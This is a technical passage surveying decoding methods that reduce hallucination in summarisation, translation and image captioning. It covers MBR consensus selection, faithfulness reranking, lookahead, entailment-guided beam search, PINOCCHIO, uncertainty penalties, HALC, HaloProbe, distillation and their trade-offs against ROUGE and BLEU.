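Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, scored each pair of texts in both directions and gave each direction its own weight. In translation between English and German, Japanese or Chinese, with 256 samples per sentence, the effect of a weight depended mainly on the similarity function and much less on the language or the test set. Giving more weight to the reverse comparison lowered quality when the similarity function was BLEU or chrF, but usually raised it, up to a point, when the function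 was BERTScore. The study measured general quality, so the best weights for faithfulness remain unknown. Its result suggests that one can choose the function once and keep it across several languages.

Word overlap is a crude test of agreement between summaries, because two summaries can share most of their words and still contradict each other on a date. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* therefore uses MENLI, a measure built on entailment models, which gives a candidate a higher score when its content agrees with that of the other samples. The method draws 16 candidates and compares each with 64 separate reference samples. The references come from epsilon sampling, which excludes every token below a fixed probability.

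The paper's full method adds a score against the source article, but the paper also reports the effect of agreement alone. This table gives scores from FIZZ, a separate measure that splits a summary into small facts and checks each against the article (higher is better). "Default" is the summary the decoder would have returned without any choice among candidates.

| How the candidates arose | Dataset | Default | Chosen by agreement |
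|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned summarisers, epsilon sampling | CNN/DailyMail | 39.4 | 47.3 |
| Fine-tuned summarisers, epsilon sampling | XSum | 16.9 | 26.2 |
| Fine-tuned summarisers, diverse beam search | CNN/DailyMail | 68.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3, nucleus sampling | CNN/DailyMail | 25.0 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3, nucleus sampling | XSum | 22.1 | 21.4 |

Choosing among samples by agreement raised the score a great deal where the default was a random sample from a fine-tuned model. It lowered the score where the default came from a search, and it changed little for Llama 3, a general-purpose model that samples with less variation. On CNN/DailyMail, the best of the sampled summaries (47.3) was still far below the ordinary search result (68.4), though some of that gap may come from the copying that search encourages. On XSum, choosing by agreement scored 26.2, slightly above the 25.1 of diverse beam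 search, which divides the beam into groups and pushes them towards different wordings.

MENLI scores improved in most settings, but that is weak evidence of better faithfulness because the method optimises MENLI. The paper also found that MENLI slightly favours longer summaries, which tend to contain more unsupported statements.

Human raters found no gain in factuality from choosing summaries by agreement alone. Three raters per summary scored BART summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, generated with diverse beam search, on a scale from 1 to 5. The default summaries averaged 4.79 and those chosen by agreement 4.74. Adding a score against the article raised the average to 4.87. With 50 articles and scores this close to the maximum, none of these differences is reliable. The paper reports strong agreement among its raters (0.70), but this figure is inflated because it uses only the two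 raters who agreed most on each article.

The summarisation evidence therefore supports a narrow use of MBR decoding. In a fine-tuned model, it recovers much of the faithfulness lost through random sampling, but on familiar text it does not reliably beat an ordinary search.

### When the samples share an error

Müller and Sennrich state that the method works as long as the hallucination is not common in the pool. But a hallucination can be selected without being in the majority, even when it makes up only half the pool. For example, a pool might contain "We found him", "We have found him" and two identical copies of "Do not pass it". The two correct translations have a similarity of 0.86 to each other and zero to the hallucinations, so each averages 0.29 across the other three samples. Each copy of the hallucination matches the other perfectly and averages 0.33, so the hallucination is selected.

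In a large pool, let e be the share of samples with the same unsupported text, and s the average similarity between two supported samples. If the two kinds have nothing in common, the unsupported text scores e and a supported one scores (1 − e) × s. The unsupported text wins if

e > s / (1 + s)

| Similarity between supported samples | Share at which the error wins |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
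| 0.3 | 23% |

The more ways a correct answer can be worded, the smaller the share of identical wrong answers needed to beat it. Stock sentences and copies of the source are therefore dangerous, as they come out the same every time. A similarity function that recognises paraphrases raises s and makes the method safer.

Choosing by agreement can also preserve errors inside otherwise good texts. Suppose a model writes the wrong year in 60% of its samples, and the decoder in effect takes a majority vote on the year. The wrong year wins 68% of the time with 5 samples and 98% of the time with 101. More samples make the vote more likely to return the model's most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong. Greedy search (temperature 0) would make the error every time, so agreement has almost the same weakness here.

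Choosing by agreement also sometimes rejects a correct detail because it is rare. Müller and Sennrich found that MBR decoding produces too few rare tokens, though the bias was milder than with beam search. Few samples contain a given rare word, so a candidate that uses it gets little support. For an unusual name or technical term, the samples may agree on a more common word that the source doesn't contain.

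MBR decoding can also only return a text that has already been sampled. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out that, over free text, its output can be no better than the best sample. If all 100 samples contain an invented sum of money, as all six of BART's candidates did for the Manchester cancer centre, the returned text will contain one too.

Drawing the samples from several models can make their errors less alike. Daheim and colleagues trained a set of related models and combined their outputs. This reduced hallucinations, and the reduction was larger when the outputs were more varied. The approach also works with hosted models from different providers, because it needs only the text they generate. Models trained on the same flawed data may still share errors.

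Comparing every pair of samples takes a lot of computation when the pool is large. A pool of 100 samples needs 9,900 comparisons, or 4,950 if the similarity function gives the same result in both directions. This is fast for word overlap but slow for a function that runs a neural network on each pair. With four models and 25 samples from each, comparing only samples from the same model cuts the number from about 10,000 to 2,500. Daheim and colleagues describe both versions. In the full comparison, a sample with an error that only one model makes can lose to the outputs of the other three, which is the reason for using several models.

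The scores can also show when to return nothing. If even the winning candidate has a low average similarity, the samples disagree and the model is probably guessing. Daheim and colleagues found this expected risk useful for deciding which inputs to leave unanswered or pass to a person. The threshold should be set using ordinary inputs of similar length, since long texts agree less in their wording even when they are all correct. The scores cannot detect an error that the samples share, because samples that repeat the same mistake score highly.

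## Adding a check against the source to the search

Beam width, length penalties and agreement among samples rank texts by the model's own output, so they cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently. Catching such an error requires a score that compares the text with its source. Developers can apply that score to finished texts, use it to guide the search during generation, or use it in training so that an ordinary search gives better texts.

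A check brings its own risk. A search returns whatever scores highest, including texts that the checker wrongly rates as supported.

### Reranking finished candidates

Reranking scores every finished candidate in the beam against the article and returns the one with the best faithfulness score instead of the most probable one. Wan and colleagues ranked BART's ten candidates for each XSum article by each of their four automatic measures and then by a weighted combination. The table gives the average scores of the top summaries under each ranking. Lower is better for DAE and higher is better for the rest.

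| Ranked by | FactCC | DAE error rate | QuestEval | BS-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model probability | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 | 89.5 |
| FactCC | 41.9 | 63.5 | 37.0 | 89.4 |
| DAE | 23.3 | 50.8 | 37.3 | 89.5 |
| QuestEval | 23.1 | 60.4 | 41.2 | 89.6 |
| BS-Fact | 22.1 | 56.3 | 38.0 | 90.2 |
| Combination | 40.1 | 51.5 | 40.1 | 89.8 |

When a measure is used to rank the outputs, its own gain is partly luck, so the changes in the other columns are better evidence. Ranking by BS-Fact cut the DAE error rate by 7 points even though DAE was not used in the ranking, so some of the improvement is probably real.

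The combination comes from a linear regression on human faithfulness labels:

score = 0.29 × FactCC − 0.29 × DAE + 1.97 × BS-Fact + 0.94 × QuestEval − 1.91

BS-Fact has the largest weight but probably not the largest influence. If all four measures run from 0 to 1, flipping the FactCC or DAE result changes the total by 0.29. Two candidates for the same article rarely differ by more than a few hundredths on BS-Fact, which changes the total by well under 0.1. The choice of candidate therefore depends mostly on two classifiers that hardly correlate with human ratings on XSum.

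The combination contains all four measures, so its improvement on them proves little, and the human ratings are a fairer test. On XSum, raters found no error in 49.5% of the reranked summaries, against 43.5% for ordinary beam search, and major errors fell from 44.5% to 36.5%. With 200 summaries per method, the 6-point gap in error-free summaries is about 1.2 standard errors if the samples are independent. The gain is plausible but half the size of the 12-point drop in DAE errors. On CNN/DailyMail, where 98.0% of the beam summaries were already free of errors, reranking reached 98.5%.

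An earlier attempt at reranking, by Falke and colleagues in 2019, made summaries less faithful. They ranked candidate summaries with general entailment models. According to Wan and colleagues, even the best of these models put 3% more unfaithful summaries in first place than before reranking. Falke and colleagues blamed domain shift and the models' reliance on shortcuts such as shared words. Relying on shared words is particularly harmful in a beam, where the candidates have nearly all their words in common. For example, a summary that swaps the winner and loser of an election overlaps with the article as much as the correct one does.

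Reranking adds little time. With BS-Fact as the ranker, Wan and colleagues needed 0.77 seconds per summary, against 0.39 for greedy search, and most of the extra time probably comes from the beam search itself. The main limit of reranking is that it can only choose among the candidates the search produces, so it cannot help in the Manchester cancer centre example, where all six of BART's candidates name an invented amount.

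### Looking ahead before choosing a token

A check that acts during the search can keep a supported text alive that the beam would otherwise have dropped. The difficulty is that faithfulness measures expect whole sentences, and a half-written summary may not have stated anything yet. Lookahead gets round this by finishing the summary first. For each of the five most probable next tokens, Wan and colleagues' system completes the summary with greedy search and scores the result against the article. Each token then gets the score

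log P(text so far, including the token) + w × h(completed summary, article)

where h is the faithfulness measure, here BS-Fact, and w sets its weight. The system discards the completions, moves on by one token and repeats the procedure.

Suppose one candidate for the next token gives the text so far a log-probability of −2.0 and leads to a completed summary with a BS-Fact of 0.88, while another gives −2.4 and 0.90. With w = 55, the value that Wan and colleagues chose for XSum, the scores are 46.4 and 47.1, so the less probable token scores higher. With w = 5, the scores are 2.4 and 2.1, so the more probable token scores higher. At a weight of 55, a gain of 0.01 in BS-Fact makes up for a probability about 1.7 times lower.

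Completing the summary is essential. When Wan and colleagues scored only the unfinished text, greedy search on XSum went from a DAE error rate of 65.4% to 64.1%. With completed summaries it reached 60.5%, which is better than an ordinary beam of width 10. This table compares the methods, with a dash where people did not rate the output:

| Method | DAE error rate, CNN/DailyMail | DAE error rate, XSum | Error-free on XSum, human raters |
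|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 8.2 | 65.4 | 45.0 |
| Beam search | 3.3 | 63.5 | 43.5 |
| Greedy search with lookahead | 5.7 | 60.5 | – |
| Beam search with reranking | 1.9 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 1.7 | 50.0 | 56.5 |
| Beam search with both | 1.1 | 41.0 | – |

The increase from 43.5% to 56.5% is about 2.6 standard errors, the most statistically secure result from human evaluation for any of these methods on XSum. The DAE error rate fell by a similar amount even though lookahead optimised only BS-Fact, so the improvement isn't just an artefact of one measure. More than four in ten summaries still contained an error.

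BS-Fact rewards words that occur in the article, so a large w pushes the search towards copying. Wan and colleagues partly guarded against this by tuning w on the average of all their measures, including overlap with the reference summaries.

Computation is the bigger obstacle. When a greedy search with lookahead writes a 20-token summary, it generates five completions at each step, or about 100 in all. At about ten tokens each on average, that is roughly 1,000 token predictions instead of 20, and beam search multiplies that number again. Wan and colleagues report 3.00 seconds per summary for beam search with lookahead, but also 33 hours for the XSum test set, or about 10 seconds per summary. The 3-second figure comes from a run with slightly weaker results (a DAE error rate of 52.5%), so it may describe a version that does less computation.

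### Entailment scores on partial texts

Any measure can replace h. Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, used entailment, the signal that had failed for Falke and colleagues, but applied it inside the search. They reasoned that a beam can still move to a different part of the search space if the problem is detected early enough.

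Their system also completes each partial summary greedily, after directing the model's attention towards source words related to what it has written so far. Without this step, the completions tended to come out alike whatever the beginning was. An entailment model then estimates the probability that the article implies the completed summary, and the search uses

(1 − α) × P(token) + α × P(article implies the completed summary)

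The check starts only after a minimum number of words, because a very short beginning may not yet contain anything that could be wrong. The paper's pseudo-code swaps the weights α and 1 − α, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method. At the paper's setting of α = 0.8, entailment gets either four times the weight of the model's probability or a quarter of it, depending on the version.

The method can change what a summary says. One XSum article is about a car accident involving the tennis player Venus Williams in which a 78-year-old man died. All five candidates from ordinary beam search said that Williams had died, but none of the candidates produced with α = 0.2 did.

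Average results are much less striking. Four people rated 50 summaries for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the method averaged 3.48, compared with 3.37 for ordinary beam search. Sridhar and Visser report statistically significant gains only over two other correction methods, so an advantage over ordinary beam search remains unproven. On CNN/DailyMail every automatic measure got worse, including FactCC, which fell from 0.35 to 0.22.

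Noise in the entailment signal probably explains much of this. In 2,000 XSum training examples, reference summaries with unsupported names had an average entailment score of 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the others, but low scores were common in both groups. Some wrong summaries also pass the check. For an article in which Malaga's striker Charles scores a late winner against Atletico Madrid, one version of the method generated a summary in which Atletico lost 1-0 "to Charles at the Nou Camp". This treats Charles as a team and wrongly places the match at Barcelona's stadium.

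To save time, Sridhar and Visser also tried running the check only every 2, 4 or 8 tokens. All three intervals gave identical scores on XSum, and they conclude from this that the search stays on track. But checking less often lost most of the gain on SummaC-ZS, an entailment-based measure. The score was −0.340, compared with −0.289 for checking at every token and −0.358 for plain beam search.

### Blocking words without support

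The check can use signals from inside the summariser instead of a separate model. *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents PINOCCHIO, a constrained beam search that uses such signals to forbid words that the source probably doesn't support.

One explanation for why summarisers guess is that they learn to do so from their training summaries. In a sample of 43 XSum summaries about football transfers, 88% named the player's position, often without support in the article. A model trained on such summaries gives a low probability, perhaps 12%, to leaving the position out. If it gives "midfielder" a higher probability than that, a summary that says "midfielder" is more probable than one that names no position, even when the guess is probably wrong. For one article, BART turned the striker Brian Graham, signed on a free transfer, into "midfielder Scott Graham on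 loan".

PINOCCHIO runs eight yes-or-no tests on each proposed token, and the token may stay if it passes any one of them. The tests fall into three groups:

- The model is confident, meaning that its next-token probabilities have low entropy.
- The source words that receive the most attention resemble the token in form or meaning.
- The token is very common, like "the" or "of", and so unlikely to carry an invented fact.

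If no leading candidate passes the check, the search removes the last token from every text in the beam, bans the paths that led there and tries again. After backtracking too many times, it stops and returns nothing. It also discards outputs that required backtracking several times and have high average entropy.

PINOCCHIO sometimes returns nothing, which makes its results harder to interpret. It skipped 26% of the XSum test articles and 60% of the inputs in a second task, describing a scientific concept based on research papers. On CNN/DailyMail, where summaries stay close to the article, it skipped 0.4%. Expert annotators rated the consistency of the summaries with the source from 1 to 5. The middle row below gives BART's average without the inputs that PINOCCHIO skipped, calculated using the scores that King and colleagues give for those inputs.

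| | XSum | Scientific concepts |
|---|---|---|
| BART, all inputs | 3.91 | 3.61 |
| BART, only inputs that PINOCCHIO answered | 4.06 | 3.70 |
| PINOCCHIO | 4.19 | 4.08 |

About half of the improvement on XSum comes from abstaining on hard inputs, while most of the improvement on scientific concepts comes from better wording. The number of perfect summaries also rose in both tasks, from about 81 to 89 on XSum and from 56 to 82 on scientific concepts, so abstaining did not simply discard good summaries.

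Whether that counts as success depends on how useful an empty answer is. In the human comparison by Sridhar and Visser, PINOCCHIO scored 3.21, below plain beam search, but their automatic evaluation gave missing summaries a low score, and missing summaries may have lowered the human ratings too. Skipping is useful in a product that can pass difficult documents to a person.

The tests check single words, so they miss errors in how words fit together. In a sample of 20 faulty outputs, King and colleagues found three frequent causes: wrong paraphrases, treating different things as the same, and trouble with mathematical notation. A model's confidence is also an unreliable sign that the source supports a word, since a model can be very sure of a stock phrase. King and colleagues set the thresholds by hand on about 20 samples per dataset, and preliminary experiments suggested that the settings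 for BART do not simply carry over to PEGASUS, so changing the model means setting them again.

### Penalising the model's uncertainty

A search can subtract a penalty when the model appears to lack information, instead of forbidding a token outright. Cao and colleagues do this with their reject option, which the summariser learns to use for details that it cannot predict from the article. The training and the penalty both raised the share of summaries that DAE accepted. With a beam of 6 on XSum, the share was 34.6% for the ordinary model, 39.1% after the new training with no penalty in the search, and 43.4% with a penalty weight of 5. On FactCC the rates were 22.8%, 26.1% and 32.3%, so the penalty added more than the training did.

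The rejection signal tracks whether a detail is true more closely than whether the article supports it. The model rejected most false details but only 25% of those that were true but missing from the article. It therefore lets through many correct additions, which is a problem if the output may contain only what the article supports. Cao and colleagues also point out that a figure that requires arithmetic on numbers in the article is hard to predict, so the training procedure might treat it as noise and the model might learn to avoid it. Raising the weight that discourages rejection from 1 to 2 cut the share of true details rejected from about 15% to 6.8%, but it also cut the share of false details rejected from 78% to 69%.

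Training an ensemble gives a different estimate of uncertainty, without any new kind of token. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, trained five copies of a model and ranked partial texts by

log p(y|x) − λ × u(y|x)

where u adds up the uncertainty over the tokens and λ sets the size of the penalty. They split the uncertainty at each step into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the five models' predictions, and it is high when each model finds many next words plausible. Epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus that amount, and it is high when the models contradict one another.

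An example with three models and three possible tokens shows the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If every model gives each token a probability of 1/3, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1.10. Each model's own entropy is also 1.10, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If each model instead gives 0.98 to a different token, the averaged prediction is still 1/3 for each token, with an entropy of 1.10, but each model's own entropy is only 0.11. The remaining 0.99 is epistemic. In the first case, there may just be several good ways to continue the text. In the second, the models have learned different things, and at most one of them is right.

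Across four captioning models, epistemic uncertainty correlated with invented objects more strongly (0.27 to 0.36) than aleatoric uncertainty did (0.13 to 0.30). The table shows how penalising each kind of uncertainty affected one captioner.

| Penalty | Objects mentioned | Absent objects | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Epistemic, λ = 20 | 7,078 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
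| Epistemic, λ = 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric, λ = 1 | 6,800 | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Aleatoric, λ = 4 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

Under the strongest aleatoric penalty, more than a quarter of the captions were phrases such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". Such sentences are highly predictable, so they receive almost no penalty. The epistemic penalty is gentler, but at λ = 80 it removed about 670 correct mentions along with about 170 false ones.

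Among sentences describing a table, 79% were faithful with ordinary beam search, 84% at λ = 10 and 80% at λ = 20. Each figure comes from only 100 sentences, so a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. Yet the same kind of uncertainty was very good at separating inputs the model described faithfully from those it did not. When Xiao and Wang sorted the ordinary outputs by average uncertainty, 99% of the most certain 5% were faithful, compared with 41% of the least certain 5%. Likewise, Guerreiro and colleagues found that log-probability was better at flagging bad translations than at choosing between candidates.

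The formula partly explains this because, as Xiao and Wang note, the uncertainty depends on the context, not on the token that follows. Like the penalty that Cao and colleagues use, it therefore matters only when a beam holds several different beginnings, and then it favours those that are easy to continue. The method also requires running five models to get a warning that a single model's log-probability provides with no extra computation.

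### Checking against an image

Image descriptions allow a more direct check, since a separate model can compare the words with the picture. *HALC* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines two such checks. When the model describing the image writes a word that could be an invented object, attribute or relation, a detector finds the region of the image that best fits the word. HALC then crops the image around that region at several sizes and computes the next-token probabilities for each crop.

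In one HALC example, a man on a beach holds a clock, but the model writes "surfboard". The probability of "clock" rises sharply at one crop size, while that of "surfboard" changes gradually. HALC picks the pairs of crops whose predictions differ most and amplifies the difference within each pair, which makes "clock" the top-ranked word. HALC uses the detector's region only as a starting point, so the detector doesn't need to be right and will even find a region for a surfboard that isn't there.

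The second check is the beam search itself. It ranks the resulting texts by how well they match the whole image according to BLIP, a model that scores the similarity of pictures and text. On 500 photographs, the share of LLaVA-1.5 descriptions with an absent object fell from 18.7% with ordinary beam search to 13.8%. For MiniGPT-4 it fell from 29.6% to 17.8%. Chen and colleagues then varied the beam width:

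| Beam width | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% |
| 2 | 22.0% |
| 3 | 26.0% |
| 5 | 29.6% |
| 8 | 33.3% |

Most of the gain is gone by width 8. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the matching model, which makes mistakes and is less able to pick the best text from a larger pool. Dalal and colleagues' calculation predicts this pattern for a noisy scorer. The matching score may also contribute less than it seems, because with random ranking instead of BLIP the rate was 26.6%, still far below the 36.0% at width 1.

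Many other methods for images use attention as the signal, assuming that a model attends less to the picture when it invents an object. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) show in *HaloProbe* that averages can make this seem true when it isn't. In 5,000 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, real objects received more attention on average than invented ones, but at most positions in the text the invented objects received as much or more.

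Both statements can be true because attention to the image falls as the text gets longer, and invented objects tend to come late. Suppose attention averages 0.30 early in the text and 0.10 late for real objects, and 0.32 early and 0.12 late for invented ones. If 80% of the real objects and 20% of the invented ones come early, the overall averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones. Invented objects get more attention at both positions but less overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. A search that rewards attention would therefore partly reward words for coming early.

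HaloProbe therefore estimates two things separately. One classifier, f, uses detailed attention values and the model's confidence. It learns from data in which real and invented objects are equally common at each position, so it cannot use position as a shortcut. Another, g, estimates how often objects are real given only their position and whether the text has mentioned them before. The combined probability that an object is real is

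f × g / (f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g))

If f is 0.4, the evidence from inside the model is slightly against the object. The combined probability is then 0.86 early in the text, where g might be 0.9, and 0.5 later, where g might be 0.6.

A beam search then ranks candidate descriptions by these probabilities. Zohrabi and colleagues report that this reduces invented objects more than methods that alter the model's internal activations, while keeping the text fluent. Because g favours early and repeated objects, a search that follows the score too closely could select short or repetitive descriptions, so length and the number of distinct objects are worth tracking too.

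### Moving the gain into the model

A check during the search costs time for every output. Distillation pays most of that cost once. Wan and colleagues used their slow decoders to write summaries of the training articles and then trained a new copy of BART on both sets of summaries:

loss = loss on the human summaries + λ × loss on the generated summaries

with λ = 1. The new model, the student, runs with plain greedy search.

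| XSum | DAE error rate | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, greedy search | 65.4 | 0.39 |
| Reranking by BS-Fact | 56.3 | 0.77 |
| Student of reranking, greedy search | 58.8 | 0.47 |
| Lookahead | 52.5 | 3.00 |
| Student of lookahead, greedy search | 58.0 | 0.49 |

Both students beat the ordinary model with a beam of 10, which scored 63.5%. The lookahead student kept a little over half of its teacher's gain, and the reranking student kept almost three-quarters. Generating the training summaries with lookahead took 10 hours on eight graphics processors, and training the student took 5 more, for a total of 120 processor-hours. The student saves 2.5 seconds per summary, so it makes up for that time after about 170,000 summaries. Reranking takes so little compute that its student saves less time per summary and needs several times as many summaries to make up for its training.

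The process can also be repeated, with each student writing the training summaries for the next. After five rounds of reranking by BS-Fact, the DAE error rate with greedy search was 45.9%, lower than for any single round of search except lookahead combined with reranking. But because BS-Fact chose the summaries in every round, any bias it has toward copied wording could have accumulated. Wan and colleagues did not have people rate the students' summaries, and a team that repeats the process should collect such ratings after each round.

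Distillation shows the model only a good summary. Preference training uses the same material but shows the model two summaries of the same article and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Ye and colleagues train this way on their pairs of summaries from different decoders, using several imperfect faithfulness measures to choose the better summary. If two summaries are identical up to the year of a vaccine's approval, the words before the year contribute equally to both probabilities and cancel out, so only the year and the words after it affect training.

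Training optimizes for the measures that decide the preferences, including their faults. Cao and colleagues compared their model with one trained by reinforcement learning, using rewards from a classifier that detects false names and numbers. That model had the lowest rate of false details according to the same classifier (7.5%, against 10.8% for theirs), but fewer of its summaries passed DAE's check (40.8% against 43.4%). The problem was worse for captioning models trained on CIDEr rewards, which invented more objects. Using several measures reduces this risk only if they fail in different ways. FactCC and BS-Fact both favor copied text, so combining them would not correct that bias.

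### Choosing a method

The reliability of the checker matters more than where the check enters the search, so it should be tested first. The test should compare candidates for the same input, because a checker can separate easy articles from hard ones and still be useless for ranking candidates within a beam. One way is to generate ten candidates for each of 100 inputs, have the checker pick one, and ask people to compare it with the text the search would have returned. Suppose they prefer the checker's choice 22 times and the search's 10 times, with ties on the rest. The difference of 12 is about twice its standard error (√32, or 5.7), which is enough to justify going on, but a result of 17 to 15 would not be. The finished system should be evaluated with a different measure from the one used to choose candidates.

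With a checker that passes, the choice depends on the budget:

- **Little extra computation, or a hosted model.** Reranking is the natural start. It needs only the finished texts, so it also works on samples from a chat model, and it allows a slow but accurate checker because the number of calls per input is small. Current language-model judges are an obvious candidate, though the reranking experiments described here used older measures.
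- **Several times the computation, and access to the model's probabilities.** Lookahead makes sense if the candidates in the beam mostly share the same error, so that reranking has nothing to choose from. It needs a fast checker, since it makes many calls for each output token.
- **A large and steady volume.** Distillation or preference training is worth the fixed cost, provided that the inputs stay similar to those used in training.

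A faster compromise is to run beam search with reranking on every input and save lookahead for inputs that trigger a warning, such as an unusually low average log-probability. At Wan and colleagues' speeds, if a tenth of the inputs trigger the warning, the average time is 0.77 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 1.1 seconds per summary. No one has tested this combination.

If the checker fails the test, adding it to the search will probably do more harm than good, and a stronger search will make the harm worse. The remaining signal is the model's own uncertainty, which the evidence favours using to decide whether to answer rather than which words to choose. When uncertainty is high, a system can return nothing, as PINOCCHIO does with its hardest articles, or pass the input to a person. Teams that can retrain the model can also use Cao and colleagues' reject training, which improved the automatic scores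 even before they added the penalty to the search.

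## What faithful settings cost in ROUGE, fluency and coverage

Decoding settings that make outputs more faithful often lower another score. Some of these drops reflect problems for the reader, such as missing facts or clumsy sentences. Others result from how the score is calculated. ROUGE, for example, can fall simply because an output leaves out a detail that appears in the reference but isn't supported by the source.

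### ROUGE at different beam widths

In the summarisation experiment by Wan and colleagues, wider beams made summaries much more faithful on CNN/DailyMail and changed them little on XSum. ROUGE-L followed a different pattern:

| Beam width | CNN/DailyMail, BART | CNN/DailyMail, PEGASUS | XSum, BART | XSum, PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.93 | 30.20 | 36.16 | 38.53 |
| 2 | 30.78 | 30.67 | 36.76 | 39.09 |
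| 4 | 30.44 | 30.82 | 36.96 | 39.35 |
| 10 | 29.99 | 30.66 | 37.11 | 39.43 |

For BART on CNN/DailyMail, widening the beam from 1 to 10 lowered ROUGE-L by almost one point and cut the DAE error rate by more than half. Tuning BART on ROUGE-L would therefore have selected greedy search, the least faithful of these settings. PEGASUS improved on both scores on the same articles, so greater faithfulness does not always lower ROUGE-L. On XSum, ROUGE-L was highest with the widest beam for both models, although human raters saw no clear difference between BART's greedy and beam summaries.

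Shaham and Levy (2021), in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, tested much wider beams. BART's ROUGE-L on XSum was 35.5 at width 1, between 36.2 and 36.6 at every width from 2 to 20, 35.7 at 80 and 28.1 at 320. In English-to-French translation, BLEU was 40.8 at width 4, 38.7 at 80 and 11.8 at 320. These scores come from searches without length normalisation, but the trends were similar with it. Overlap scores are therefore good at showing when a beam is wide enough to severely degrade the output, but they vary too little to help choose between reasonable widths.

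### Unsupported details in the references

Checking outputs against the source usually lowered ROUGE-L in Wan and colleagues' tests. On XSum, BART scored 37.11 with a beam of 10, 36.42 with reranking, 35.27 with lookahead and 34.71 with both. On CNN/DailyMail, lookahead lowered the score from 29.99 to 28.66, while reranking left it almost unchanged at 30.08. Repeated distillation caused a larger drop on XSum, where the student's ROUGE-L fell from 36.59 after the first round to 33.60 after the fifth.

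Part of the drop in ROUGE comes from the reference summaries. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of XSum's human-written summaries, and a summary without that content matches them less.

Suppose an article reports that a fire damaged a school in Leeds on Monday but gives no cause. The journalist knows the cause and writes the reference summary "Arson caused the fire at a Leeds school". ROUGE-L is twice the length of the longest shared word sequence, divided by the total number of words in both texts.

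| Summary | Does the article support it? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Fire damaged a Leeds school on Monday | Yes | 2 × 4 / (7 + 8) = 53% |
| Arson caused the fire at a Leeds school | No, but true | 2 × 8 / (8 + 8) = 100% |
| A gas leak caused the fire at a Leeds school | No, and false | 2 × 7 / (10 + 8) = 78% |

The summary with the invented gas leak scores 25 points higher than the supported one because it follows the reference's sentence pattern. A model trained on such references learns this pattern, and a search that removes the invented detail also loses the overlap with the reference.

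Maynez and colleagues used an entailment classifier to pick one of four systems' summaries for each article. Compared with always using the best system, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-L from 31.27 to 28.87. Some of that loss arose because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE. After further training on human judgments of faithfulness, the classifier picked 31.7% faithful summaries with a ROUGE-L of 30.12, a similar gain in faithfulness with about half the loss in ROUGE-L.

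The loss in ROUGE, fluency or coverage also depends on which text the checker replaces. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* tests reranking 16 candidates with FENICE, a measure that splits a summary into small facts and checks them against the article. The table gives the scores before and after reranking, with FIZZ as a separate measure of faithfulness.

| Candidates | Dataset | ROUGE-L | FIZZ |
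|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models, epsilon sampling | CNN/DailyMail | 33.4 → 34.1 | 39.4 → 55.8 |
| Fine-tuned models, epsilon sampling | XSum | 30.6 → 31.0 | 16.9 → 28.8 |
| Fine-tuned models, diverse beam search | CNN/DailyMail | 31.6 → 30.7 | 68.4 → 68.9 |
| Fine-tuned models, diverse beam search | XSum | 34.6 → 30.0 | 25.1 → 33.2 |
| Llama 3, nucleus sampling | CNN/DailyMail | 28.3 → 28.7 | 25.0 → 31.1 |
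| Llama 3, nucleus sampling | XSum | 13.2 → 13.2 | 22.1 → 27.4 |

A random sample from a fine-tuned model is often a poor summary by any standard, so replacing it raised both scores. A summary found by search already resembles the training references, and moving away from it on XSum lowered the score by 4.6 points. FENICE and FIZZ work similarly, so some of the FIZZ gains may come from a shared bias.

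### When BLEU and hallucinations rise together

A decoder setting can also raise an overlap score while making the output less faithful. When Wang and Sennrich tested a translation model with label smoothing on unfamiliar texts, increasing the beam width from 1 to 4 raised BLEU from 10.6 to 11.2 but also raised the hallucination rate from 27% to 33%. BLEU fell only at width 50, to 9.4.

A rough calculation shows how BLEU can rise even as hallucinations become more frequent. It treats BLEU as an average over sentences, which is not exactly right. If hallucinated translations score 2 on average, the other 73% of translations at width 1 must average 13.8 to give 10.6 overall. At width 4, the other 67% must average 15.7 to give 11.2. The gain of about two points on the usable translations more than offsets the six extra hallucinations per hundred. Hallucinations lower BLEU only slightly here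 because even the usable translations of unfamiliar text score low.

Comparing two models by BLEU can be misleading in the same way. At beam width 4, the model with label smoothing and standard training scored higher than the model with minimum risk training and no label smoothing (11.2 against 10.2), but it also had a higher hallucination rate (33% against 29%).

### Whether overlap scores still guide the choice

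Recent studies give little reason to choose a decoder by ROUGE or BLEU. In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), both scores correlated weakly or negatively with human judgments of language models' summaries on most datasets, and BLEU correlated negatively on scientific papers. The paper attributes this to the models' heavy rephrasing, which means a good summary may share few words with the reference. On patents, however, ROUGE-1 correlated well with human judgments, probably because a synonym can change what a patent claims.

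The 2025 review *The illusion of a perfect metric* collects many studies in which automatic metrics correlated inconsistently with human judgment or not at all. Language models used as judges did better, but their agreement with people was still low to moderate and varied a lot between methods.

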